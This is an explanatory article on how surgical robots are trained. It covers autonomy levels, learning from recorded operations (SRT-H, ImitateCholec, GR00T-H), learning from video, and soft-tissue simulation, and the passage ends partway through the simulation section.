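# Training surgical robots safely and at scale: simulation, animal trials and the checking of outcomes

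## What do surgical robots do today, and what would it mean to train one?

A surgical robot holds and moves instruments in a patient's body during an operation. The first one used was an industrial arm that Yik San Kwoh and colleagues in Long Beach, California, adapted in 1985 to place a needle for a brain biopsy. According to *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the arm worked in three patients before the company marketing it refused, on safety grounds, to let the operations continue.

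Most of the robots that hospitals later bought are teleoperated. A surgeon moves the instruments from a console, and the robot makes no decisions. The best known is the da Vinci. The surgeon sits a few metres from the operating table, watches video from a camera inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. Arms at the table hold thin instruments that enter through small cuts and copy the surgeon's movements. The machine filters out hand tremor and scales the motion down, so that a large hand movement becomes a small one in the body. Its maker, Intuitive (2026), counted about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations in 2025, some 18% more than in 2024, and had 11,395 systems installed by the end of March 2026. Schmidgall and colleagues report that surgeons in the United States remove about 85% of cancerous prostates with a robot's help.

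### Levels of autonomy

Teleoperation is at the low end of a scale of autonomy that engineers borrowed from self-driving cars. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels, based on how much of an operation the robot decides and does itself.

| Level | What the robot does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci in plain teleoperation |
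| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement that the surgeon steers throughout | A software barrier that stops an instrument from entering a forbidden zone |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task after the surgeon sets it up and starts it | AquaBeam, which cuts away prostate tissue with a water jet along a mapped area |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for this patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which plans and mills the bone for a knee or hip implant |
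| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" performing an operation while a senior surgeon supervises; none is on sale |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs whole operations with no human involved | A robot surgeon; none exists |

The difference between level 1 and level 2 is easiest to see in dentistry, where robots of both kinds place implants. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) explains that with a level 1 robot the dentist holds the drill and the arm keeps it on course, while a level 2 robot drills the hole itself and the dentist watches.

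Sources disagree about which level real machines belong to. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0, as do Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Others reserve level 0 for hand-held tools and start every robot at level 1. This is only a difference in labels, but the disagreement about the upper levels is more serious. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue. They call the pacemaker level 5 "in all but name". By Yang and colleagues' wording, level 4 is too high for the laser, which follows a programme set by the surgeon and makes no medical decision.

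Part of the trouble is that one number has to cover several functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) summarises an international technical report that splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot generates the options and executes the chosen one, while the surgeon makes the selection and monitors the result.

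Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) give the fullest count of surgical robots on the market in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They screened 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023 in the databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, and found 49 surgical robots. They rated each robot's autonomy from level 1 to level 5, and put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The three at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records, including all three at level 3.

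Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. Reviews from autumn 2026 still rely on it, including *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026), which reports that no commercial system has reached level 4 or 5. The FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous, teleoperative capabilities*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. That total may use a different definition from Lee and colleagues' 49, so the difference is weak evidence of growth. There is clearer evidence that the agency is interested in the higher levels. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency published a 50-page draft on what makers of surgical robots should submit, and that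 it scheduled a two-day workshop for December on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities.

### Why people want more autonomy, and why surgeons hesitate

A teleoperated robot doesn't save surgeons time, because one surgeon must still work at the console for the whole operation. It also adds the cost of buying the machine and training surgeons to use it. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) concludes that the human operator will remain the limiting factor until robots do more by themselves.

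Surgeons are scarce and are forecast to become scarcer. Prat and colleagues cite a World Health Organization projection that the world will be short of 12.9 million health workers by 2030, 1.94 million of them doctors. For the United States, *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons by 2036. That range probably covers physicians of every specialty, since projections for all doctors together are similar, in which case the shortage of surgeons alone would be much smaller. The paper also argues that surgical results vary a great deal with the surgeon's experience and fatigue and with the hospital's resources, and that a machine that performed a step the same way each time could reduce this variation. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) adds that robots could help in emergencies and in places where no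 expert surgeon is at hand.

These arguments require different kinds of robot. A robot that evens out quality could work at level 1 or 2 with the surgeon beside it. A robot that eases a shortage has to free the surgeon for other patients, which a level 2 robot does not do because a qualified person still has to watch it throughout. Schmidgall and colleagues imagine one surgeon supervising several operations at once. That would take at least level 3, where Yang and colleagues no longer expect close oversight. The shortage argument therefore depends on a kind of robot that hardly exists for soft tissue.

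Surgeons who write about the subject tend not to go as far as supporting full autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues welcome autonomous devices but want the surgeon to keep final authority at every step. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of how surgeons control robots, says that experimental machines have stitched intestine together under supervision and in controlled conditions, but that this does not show they can manage an operation or a patient. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunction to rise as human oversight falls.

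Automation may also leave surgeons with less practice. Trainees build confidence on the routine steps of an operation, and *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that machines may take over those steps first. A less practised surgeon would then have to step in when the robot failed, which is likely to be the hardest moment of the case. It is also unsettled who would be liable for the harm. Nordqvist cites a 2026 white paper that names clinicians, health systems and developers as parties who might share liability.

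### What training means

The autonomy in today's cleared robots comes almost entirely from programming. For example, engineers wrote the rules a bone-milling robot uses to turn a scan into a cutting path. Lee and colleagues found only two robots whose FDA records mentioned machine learning, and in those it helped with tasks such as steering the camera or matching the patient's position to a scan. Training a robot to perform surgery is different, and explaining it requires a few terms.

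A *policy* is the trained program that repeatedly turns the latest camera images and instrument positions into the robot's next movements. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it produces the right movements, so nobody writes the policy's rules by hand.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task that includes both the video and the motion of the instruments. Teleoperated robots are well suited to recording demonstrations because they must measure the surgeon's movements to copy them.

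*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. For each recorded moment, the training procedure compares the movement the policy proposes with the one the surgeon made, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. The gallbladder robot SRT-H learned from surgeons' recordings in this way. Schmidgall and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the method. A small error can carry the robot into a situation that no recording contains, where it has no example to follow. A policy that only copies will also usually do no better than the people it copies.

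*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error against a score, called the reward. At each step the robot observes the state of the scene, acts, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The method doesn't require demonstrations, although they can shorten the search. It does require a great many attempts, most of them bad at first, so researchers usually run it in simulation. Someone must also define how to score an operation as a number.

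### Why surgery is harder to learn than factory work

A factory robot handles the same rigid part in the same place thousands of times a day. If it spoils one, the part is scrapped, and an inspection can find the fault within minutes. A surgical robot works on soft tissue that moves and varies between patients, its mistakes can injure someone, and some of those injuries take much longer to detect.

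Soft tissue stretches, slips and tears, and a pull in one place changes the shape of everything near it, so a map made before the operation goes out of date once the surgeon starts moving organs. Bone keeps its shape, which probably helps explain why robots have been milling it under supervision for years. Training on other kinds of objects transfers poorly to soft tissue. Nelson and colleagues describe a suturing test in which several general-purpose robot models, trained on large collections of everyday handling tasks, did clearly worse than a policy trained only on suturing recordings.

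Many steps are also irreversible. Unlike a robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf, one that cuts the wrong duct cannot undo its mistake. Training by trial and error on patients is therefore unacceptable, at least for any step where an error does harm.

Disasters in surgery are rare and recordings of operations that went wrong are hard to come by, so a policy's training data contain few examples of what it most needs to avoid. Engineers normally test a machine by working through the unusual cases, but Schmidgall and colleagues argue that in surgery nobody can list them all beforehand.

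The last difficulty is delay. A weld can be judged at once, but a cancer operation that looks perfect on the day may leave behind cells that cause a recurrence, the return of the cancer, years later. A training procedure that needs a score after each attempt cannot wait that long, so it has to use an earlier measure, which may not agree with the eventual result.

### The ladder of test settings

Because of these difficulties, developers work up through a series of settings, each closer to a patient than the one below.

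The first stage is simulation, which uses a computer model of the robot and the tissue. It costs little, harms no one, and can be reset after every mistake. But the simulated tissue is only as realistic as the model, and cutting and tearing are among the hardest things to simulate.

Work on a phantom, an artificial organ often made of silicone, uses the real robot, with its camera, friction and small position errors, but phantoms don't vary much from one copy to the next. Ex vivo work uses tissue or organs removed from a dead animal or person. It adds real tissue deformation, fat and membranes that get in the way, and differences between organs, but a cut vessel does not bleed and nothing moves unless the instruments move it.

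Operating on a live, anaesthetised animal adds bleeding, breathing, a heartbeat and the risk that the animal's condition will worsen during surgery. But the animal is usually healthy, and its anatomy differs from a person's. Only human patients have the disease itself, such as an inflamed gallbladder or a tumour with no visible edge, and they may also have scars from earlier operations. They are also the only subjects researchers can follow to learn whether the surgery achieved its intended outcome.

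Surgical robots have learned to do some tasks autonomously. Nelson and colleagues cite work in which robots drew tissue aside and packed gauze in living subjects. A May 2026 review that Nordqvist summarises found the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery only in ex vivo tissue and in animals.

Each setting can be used to train the robot or to test it. In training, experience in the setting changes the robot's policy. Quantity and variety matter most, and a failed attempt can be as useful as a success. In testing, the policy stays fixed while its performance is measured, so the setting should resemble the operation in question and the policy should not have practised on the same cases.

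Testing a robot also takes many operations. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of operations, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails 31% of the time would therefore complete eight operations out of eight about once in twenty tries. To rule out, with the same confidence, a disaster that happens in one operation in a thousand takes about 3,000 operations without one.

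Confusing training with testing leads to mistakes. A policy trained in a simulator may come to rely on the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal this. A first test of a finished policy in live animals may take a few pigs, whereas training by trial and error would take as many as the method required. Surgeons working from consoles already produce recordings of operations on patients with real disease, and a policy can learn from these long before anyone would let it operate on a patient.

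## How does a robot learn to operate from recorded surgery?

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy only to copy recorded movements. The hard parts are collecting good recordings and stopping the robot's small errors from growing.

### What a recording contains

Many research groups record on the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci that lets laboratories read and command the robot's movements. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. A person sits at the console and operates on a dead pig's gallbladder while a computer saves images and motion 30 times a second. Each set has two images from the endoscope, the camera that looks into the body, and one from a small camera on each of the two moving instruments. The robot's sensors supply the motion data: the position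 of each instrument's tip (three numbers), its orientation (four numbers) and the angle of its jaws. The computer saves both the pose the operator commanded and the pose the arm reached.

Images and motion must be matched to the same instant, but every sensor's readings arrive late, some later than others. Hansen and colleagues sampled all their sensors together, but the sensors had no common clock, so an exact match isn't guaranteed. Yee, Oh and colleagues measured the delays in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026). Their robot went on to operate on live rabbits. They fixed sensors to a hand-held instrument, had a robot arm move it along a known path and compared the sensor readings with the arm's record of its motion. The depth readings lagged by about 350 milliseconds and the tilt readings by about 25. Shifting each stream back by its own delay cut the depth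 error from 2.7 to 1.4 millimetres. In a simulator, a policy trained with this correction lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts, compared with 19% without it.

The robot's measurements of its own position are also imperfect. A da Vinci moves its instruments with cables, and Nelson and colleagues note that the cables stretch and wear differently on each machine. Surgical policies therefore usually predict how far the instrument tip should move from its current position, rather than a location in space, so that a constant error in the measured position cancels out. The 2024 paper *Surgical Robot Transformer* (SRT) showed that policies could learn from a da Vinci's approximate measurements without further correction.

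### Copying in short runs

Imitation learning trains a policy π to minimize the average of |π(*o*) − *a*| over all recorded moments. Here *o* is the policy's input (the images, and often an instruction in words), π(*o*) is the movement it proposes, and *a* is the movement the person made. Some policies use the squared difference or a related measure instead.

The inputs in *o* need to be chosen carefully, because a policy will use any clue that predicts the recorded action. Yee and colleagues left the current jaw opening out of *o*. Jaws that are closing at one moment are nearly always closing at the next, so a policy given the jaw opening learned to keep closing the jaws whatever the images showed.

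A policy that chose each step separately at 30 steps a second would make 600 decisions in a 20-second movement. Most surgical policies now predict a run of steps at once, called an action chunk. The best-known design is the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that predicts 60 steps, or two seconds of motion. The robot carries out the first 20, and the policy then predicts a new chunk from fresh images. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also acts on a short part of each prediction and then plans again.

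Chunks of 20 steps cut the 600 decisions to 30, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake. A person often holds an instrument still for a moment before moving it, and the robot can't tell from a single image of a motionless instrument whether to wait or move. A two-second chunk helps because it usually spans the pause. However, the robot doesn't react to anything new while it carries out a chunk, so very long chunks are dangerous near delicate tissue.

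### Why small errors compound

If a gripper stops three millimetres short, it is in a position that no demonstrator put it in, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

A rough calculation shows how much errors can compound. Suppose the policy makes a wrong move with a small probability ε at each of *T* decisions. If it always recovered at once, it would make about ε*T* wrong moves on average. If it never recovered, every decision after an error would also be wrong, and the average would be about ε*T*²/2. With 600 decisions and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is 0.06 wrong moves with immediate recovery and about 18 with none. Real policies fall somewhere between, and training on recordings of people recovering from errors brings them closer to the lower figure.

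Researchers therefore record recoveries on purpose. A common method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which researchers train a policy, run it, record the right response to the situations it gets into, and train again. Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a version of it for stitching in *SutureBot*. They ran an early policy to find its usual failures, then put the robot in those failed positions and recorded a person finishing the task from there. Of their 1,890 demonstrations, 454 are recoveries of this kind.

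Small failure rates also compound when an operation has many steps that must all succeed. If a robot completes each of 17 steps 95% of the time and failures are independent, it completes the whole sequence 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷). At 99% a step, the figure is 84%. To finish 95% of sequences, it would need about 99.7% at every step. The alternative is to let the robot try again, which works when a gripper misses but not when a cut is in the wrong place. If the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance, it fails a step only once in 400 times and finishes 96% of sequences.

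### SRT-H, the gallbladder robot

The Johns Hopkins group's SRT learned short tasks, each with its own policy. According to NVIDIA, whose processors the group used, the tasks were lifting tissue, handling a needle and suturing, and SRT learned them from 20 hours of video and motion data. NVIDIA also reports that in trials on chicken and pork, the robot picked up a needle it had dropped, although nobody had trained it to do so.

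In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried a longer stretch of surgery, the middle part of a gallbladder removal. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, mostly through small cuts. In this part of the operation, the surgeon closes and cuts two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. Kim and colleagues divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to a start position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these eight tasks, counting the returns, on the right tube.

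SRT-H has two policies. Every three seconds, the upper policy, called the planner, takes the five latest endoscope images and outputs the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube"; a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting; and a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right". Depending on the flag, the lower policy receives either the task or the correction and turns it into about two seconds of motion. The news article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the planner's accuracy as 97% for the next task, 95% for the flag and 70% for choosing among 18 corrections. At one decision every three seconds, a planner with 97% accuracy would give the wrong task about three times in five minutes. The robot could evidently tolerate such errors, probably because the planner soon issued a new instruction.

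#### The recordings behind it

Hansen and colleagues released the recordings as ImitateCholec, which contains 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. The recordings total about 20 hours, or about four seconds each on average. For the recoveries, the operator began with the instruments in a wrong place, for example beside the tube instead of around it, and then completed the task. During training, the correction flag was "yes" for recoveries and "no" for ordinary demonstrations.

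Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident made the ImitateCholec recordings, and one of them made about 94%. A policy trained on these recordings therefore mostly copies the habits of one person who is not a surgeon.

The collection is also less varied than its 18,000 recordings might suggest, because they all come from 34 pig organs, an average of about 540 from each. To reuse an organ, the operators placed clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. Only the last repetition of each cutting task divided the tube, so the collection contains fewer than 70 real cuts. For the other repetitions, the researchers edited the recorded motion so that the scissors appeared to close. They also left out about 10% of organs because the two tubes crossed or the artery branched, so the collection has no examples of the anatomy most likely to mislead a surgeon.

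Even so, the dataset is unusually open. Anyone can download it without registering, and its licence allows any use with credit. Its documentation discloses flaws, including a camera that was mounted upside down for one organ.

#### What the robot achieved

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed all 17 tasks on all eight without anyone taking over its movements. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure. The project page of *SRT-H* (2025) has videos of some of them, including one in which the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once and the planner redirects it to a single tube. In another trial, the researchers poured red dye over the tissue to imitate blood, and the robot still worked although its training recordings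 contained nothing similar.

The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its effect. They tested the robot without corrective instructions, without the wrist cameras, without the DAgger-style extra training of the planner, and with a single policy instead of two. They compared success, time taken and recovery from bad positions, and found that the two-level design improved recovery. This fits the arithmetic above, since a robot that needs six corrections per operation would rarely finish if it couldn't make them.

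In a comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H was about 41% slower, but its instruments travelled a shorter distance and moved more smoothly. For this test the researchers modified the instruments to make the same motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs. Axel Krieger, who led the project, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene, which explains part of the difference in speed. The comparison involved only one surgeon and no patients, so it can't show whether the robot or the surgeon operates better.

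People also helped more than the headlines suggest. In the training set-up, a person first separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue, and a third robot arm held the organ still throughout. During the tests, the robot paused while people reloaded clips and changed instruments. The wrist cameras were too bulky for the small openings used in real keyhole surgery. By the wording of Yang and colleagues, SRT-H is nearer to level 2 of the autonomy scale than to level 4, where ZME Science places it. It carries out a set sequence after people have prepared the scene, although it does choose its own corrections. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy". Eight successes are too few to rule out frequent failures.

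### Pooling recordings from many robots

General-purpose robot models learn from a million or more recordings, far more than any surgical laboratory can make. Surgical datasets stayed small for years. JIGSAWS, released in 2014, contained only about three hours of recordings but remained the main benchmark for more than a decade.

| Collection | Hours | Demonstrations | Robot types | What people operated on |
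|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | about 3 | 103 | 1 | Training exercises on a table |
| SutureBot | about 6 | 1,890 | 1 | Artificial suture pad |
| ImitateCholec | about 20 | about 18,000 | 1 | Organs from dead pigs |
| Open-H-Embodiment | 780 | 125,815 | 20 | Simulations, phantoms, animal tissue and human patients |

SutureBot tested policies trained on a few hours of recorded suturing. Haworth and colleagues marked target points on the suture pad in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so they could measure how far each stitch landed from its target without giving the robot a visible mark to follow. Giving the policies the target as coloured dots drawn on the camera image cut the average error at the needle's entry point from 3.2 to 1.3 millimetres for ACT, and from 3.9 to 1.0 millimetres for π0, a general-purpose model. But with the dots, π0 pulled the needle all the way through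 in only two of ten attempts, compared with seven for ACT, which had learned from the suturing recordings alone.

Nelson and colleagues wanted to test whether a large collection of surgical recordings would help where recordings of everyday tasks had not. In April 2026 they released Open-H-Embodiment, which combines 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions, including gallbladder and suturing recordings from Johns Hopkins. Of its 780 hours, 499 come from operations on human patients, 119 from phantoms and practice benches, 84 from simulation, 75 from ex vivo tissue and only 3 from in vivo work. The in vivo category is separate from the human operations, so it presumably covers animals.

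The human recordings are less varied than their total length suggests. CMR Surgical, the British maker of the Versius robot, supplied 489 of the 499 hours, all from four kinds of operation: prostate removal, hysterectomy, hernia repair and gallbladder removal. The recordings are also harder to learn from than those of short laboratory tasks. Nelson and colleagues point out that a single image from a real operation often doesn't determine the next movement, which depends on what has happened so far and on the surgeon's preferences. People labelled part of the collection by phase of the operation, and a model trained on those labels annotated the rest of the gallbladder and hysterectomy recordings. It identified the phase correctly about 65% of the time for gallbladder removals and 75% for hysterectomies.

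#### GR00T-H

The team built GR00T-H from this collection. They started with a general-purpose NVIDIA model that takes images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. They trained it further on 601 hours of real surgical recordings, and then on a small set for each task. Versius recordings made up most of the 601 hours, so the team limited them to 20% of the training steps. The human operations therefore had much less influence than their share of the hours implies, and none of the team's comparisons isolates their contribution.

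In the main test, each model made 20 attempts at a complete stitch on a silicone pad, from picking up the needle to tying the knot. GR00T-H finished 5. The NVIDIA model without surgical training, ACT and a fourth model called LingBot-VA finished none. Most failures came when the needle had to go through the pad. GR00T-H got past that stage in 12 attempts, while ACT and the NVIDIA model each did so in 4.

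Chance alone would produce a gap of five to zero about one time in twenty. The instruments had worn and the team had replaced some cameras since the training recordings, and ACT did worse than it had in the original SutureBot tests. GR00T-H handled these changes better, which is an advantage in a hospital, but part of the gap may reflect ageing equipment rather than skill. LingBot-VA had only 50 hours of surgical training and was tested in a separate session.

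The effect of surgical pretraining shows more clearly when the team varied the amount of task-specific data. These figures are average success rates on separate parts of the stitch:

| Model | About 2 hours of suturing data | About 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 47% | 73% |
| ACT | 47% | 50% |
| NVIDIA's model without surgical training | 20% | 37% |

With a third of the data, GR00T-H and ACT did about equally well. With the full set, GR00T-H pulled ahead while ACT barely improved, so a small policy trained on one task may soon reach its limit. GR00T-H also did better on a wound that wasn't in its training data, under different lighting, averaging 54%, against 30% for NVIDIA's unmodified model and 5% for ACT.

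The team then tested GR00T-H on pork belly with the skin on, splitting the stitch into 29 steps and making ten attempts at each. It averaged 64%. It picked up the needle and tied the knots every time, but opened the wound in 4 attempts of 10 and succeeded in 2 and 3 of 10 at two thread-cutting steps. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the quick, precise motion of cutting may be the reason. They tested the steps one at a time, so errors could not build up from one to the next. If failures were independent, the success rates they list for individual steps would give less than one chance in 5,000 of completing the whole sequence, even if every unlisted step were perfect.

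GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue or a broken instrument, and its training recordings mostly show successes. The team also trained a world model on the same recordings to use as a simulator.

### Learning from video without motion

Most keyhole surgery leaves no motion data, because surgeons do it with hand-held instruments and only the video remains. In a sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 that Yee and colleagues cite, surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations. Public collections hold many videos of these operations, along with videos of robotic surgery released without motion data. If a policy could learn from video alone, the shortage of training data would largely disappear.

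SurgVIL estimates the missing motion from video. For each frame, Chen and colleagues' software adjusts the pose of a three-dimensional model of the instrument until the drawn instrument matches the real one in the image. The change in pose between frames gives a rough estimate of the movement. On test recordings with known motion, the estimated position was wrong by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle holder and 9.5 for scissors, more than the width of many of the structures a surgeon handles.

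Chen and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of data. Half of each training batch came from phantom recordings with exact motion and half from videos with estimated motion. Errors on the videos counted half as much as errors on the phantom recordings. They tested the policies on a da Vinci research robot, 20 attempts at a time.

When ACT learned to pick up a needle from 500 phantom recordings alone, it succeeded 17 times on the phantom but only once on pig liver and gallbladder. With 500 videos added, it succeeded 10 times on the pig tissue and did no worse on the phantom. Doubling the phantom recordings instead reduced successes on the pig tissue from 11 of 60 to 5 of 60 across the three kinds of policy tested. Video also helped with cutting a clipped tube beside a gallbladder. It raised the average success rate by 42 percentage points on normal ex vivo tissue, and by 23 points on tissue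 where the duct and artery had swapped sides or a person had not fully separated them.

Chen and colleagues showed in a control experiment that the estimated motion was useful in itself. They trained the needle policies on the same videos with every movement set to zero, so the training data showed real tissue but contained no information about motion. The average gain on animal tissue was 2.5 points, compared with 16.7 with the estimates.

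Estimates wrong by several millimetres still helped, even though Yee and colleagues found that an error of 2.7 millimetres ruined a step. This is probably because the phantom recordings taught the precise movements, while the videos taught the policy to find its target in a realistic scene. Policies trained only on phantoms tended to fail by going to the wrong place or depth. Taking the difference between frames also cancels any constant error.

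SurgVIL's gallbladder result is limited evidence that robots can learn from internet video. Its videos came from ImitateCholec, which the same university recorded on the same type of robot, so they are much closer to the test conditions than an ordinary hospital recording would be. SurgVIL set aside the recorded motion data and estimated the motion from the video, but it doesn't report a comparison with training on the true motion, which would have measured how much the estimation errors hurt performance. The needle videos are a better test because they came from other collections, including one of human prostate operations. On the needle task, the best policy, which also received the needle's starting position, succeeded on pig tissue in 14 of 20 attempts.

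Another approach skips estimating motion. Bao and colleagues' model first learns from video alone to predict how a surgical scene will look next. It then uses a smaller set of labelled recordings to learn which movements produce those changes. The initial training on video raised the average success rate from 63.5% to 77.8% on four simulated exercises, such as moving blocks between pegs. These exercises are much simpler than surgery on soft tissue.

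### Who holds the recordings

The largest supply of surgical motion data is inside commercial robots. Even if each da Vinci operation in 2025 lasted only an hour, together they would total about 4,000 times the length of Open-H-Embodiment. Researchers outside the manufacturer can get very little of this data. Chen and colleagues write that regulations and robot makers often restrict the collection of motion data in hospitals, and Nelson and colleagues describe the technical work needed to record from machines with closed software.

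Four makers of surgical robots, CMR Surgical, Virtual Incision, Moon Surgical and Rob Surgical, contributed to Open-H-Embodiment. Intuitive, which has by far the most recordings, did not take part, and the collection's data from Intuitive's da Vinci robots come mainly from research kits in universities. A company with a small share of the market has more to gain from pooling data than the leader does, which may be why the human recordings come almost entirely from one smaller manufacturer.

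Privacy is another obstacle. Hospitals need approval from an ethics board and must protect patients' identities before sharing recordings. Video from inside the abdomen rarely identifies anyone, but the camera also films the room as it enters and leaves the body. Recordings are more useful for training when researchers can link them to a patient's history and results, but those details need the most protection. Pig organs from a supplier raise none of these problems, which helps explain why ImitateCholec could be made public while comparable human data are scarce.

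Open-H-Embodiment shows that a company can release hundreds of hours of recordings of operations on human patients. The labels its team describes cover phases, gestures, instruments and anatomy, but not how the patients fared. A policy trained on such recordings therefore gives surgeons equal weight whether or not their patients recovered well.

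## What can a robot learn in simulation, and what is lost on real tissue?

Simulation avoids most of the obstacles to collecting recordings, because it needs no surgeon at a console, pig organs or patient consent. But a policy trained in simulation practises on an imitation of the body. The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance it loses when it moves to a real robot.

### How a simulator represents tissue

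A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every object in a scene and repeatedly calculates where each will be next, often a few thousandths of a second later. A rigid instrument is easy to represent because six numbers describe its position and orientation. Soft tissue can bend anywhere, so the simulator has to divide it into thousands of small pieces.

The *finite element method* divides a simulated organ into small blocks, usually pyramids with a triangular base. A formula for the material gives the force with which each block resists stretching and squeezing. For each tissue, the formula needs at least its stiffness and how much it narrows when stretched. At each step, the computer works out how the corners of the blocks move under these forces, gravity and the pull of the instruments. Neighbouring blocks share corners, so the computer has to solve for all the positions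 together, which is slow.

*Position-based dynamics* treats tissue as a set of particles, with rules about the distances between neighbours and the volume they enclose. In each step, the computer moves every particle as if nothing held it, then shifts the particles back towards positions that satisfy the rules. If an instrument has pulled two particles of equal mass 3 millimetres apart when they should be 2 millimetres apart, each moves back by half the excess, which is half a millimetre. If the computer repeated these corrections for long enough, the tissue would become rigid. It looks soft only because the computer stops early, so its softness depends on the number of repetitions rather than on any property of tissue.

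A later version fixes this by adding a compliance α, the inverse of stiffness. In the first round of corrections, each particle of mass *m* moves (*l* − *d*)/(2 + *m*α/Δ*t*²), where Δ*t* is the time step. When α is zero, the formula gives the rigid case again, and a larger α gives softer tissue.

Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026, *CRESSim-Neo*) built a surgical simulator on position-based dynamics, which represents tissue as particles, because they consider finite elements too slow for much of robotics. Other developers have made the same choice, according to a systematic review by Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. The reviewers accept that particles can reproduce the shape of tissue as an instrument lifts it, but say they cannot reproduce the mechanics of living tissue, which stiffens as it stretches, resists more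 in one direction than another and changes with its blood supply. Most simulators treat an organ as a uniform material.

Developers must also choose contact settings, such as the friction between an instrument and whatever it touches, and they sometimes choose unrealistic values on purpose. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a gripper with slippery pads so that a badly aligned grip would fail, even if friction might have made it hold in reality.

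#### What simulators leave out

Shahid and colleagues found that current simulators don't routinely include bleeding, smoke from instruments that burn tissue, wear on the instruments or changes in blood flow. CRESSim-Neo covers more than most simulators, including pools of blood and a suction tool that removes them, a needle pulling thread through tissue, and tissue that changes as heat seals it. But adding particles to a running scene means rebuilding the scene, unless the developer reserved the particles beforehand. This makes it awkward to simulate a sudden bleed or anything else that changes what the scene contains.

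Some simulators also simplify contact. In CRESSim-Neo's tissue-lifting task, the software attaches tissue particles to the instrument once it reaches the target, and the instrument then lifts them. Tissue attached this way presumably can't slip out of the jaws or tear, so a policy would get no practice at gripping firmly without doing damage.

Simulated images are another weakness. Wet tissue under an endoscope's lamp is full of bright reflections that shift as the camera moves, and CRESSim-Neo doesn't trace light rays, the usual way to calculate such reflections accurately. In a real operation, glare, blood, smoke and a fogged lens can all hide the place where the instrument meets the tissue.

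### Trial and error at scale

Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a reward at every step. Three of CRESSim-Neo's example tasks show how developers define them:

| Task | What the policy receives | What it controls | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a soft object | Figures calculated from the object's particles, such as its centre | A pusher that moves in two directions | How much of the object lies in a target area |
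| Pouring a fluid | Figures on where the fluid is | The container's sideways position and tilt | More fluid caught and less spilled |
| Aiming a camera | The camera image | The camera's horizontal and vertical angle | How close the target is to the centre of the image |

In the simulator's surgical tasks, the robot lifts tissue to a set height, sucks up blood, or slides an ultrasound probe until a dark area is centered in the image.

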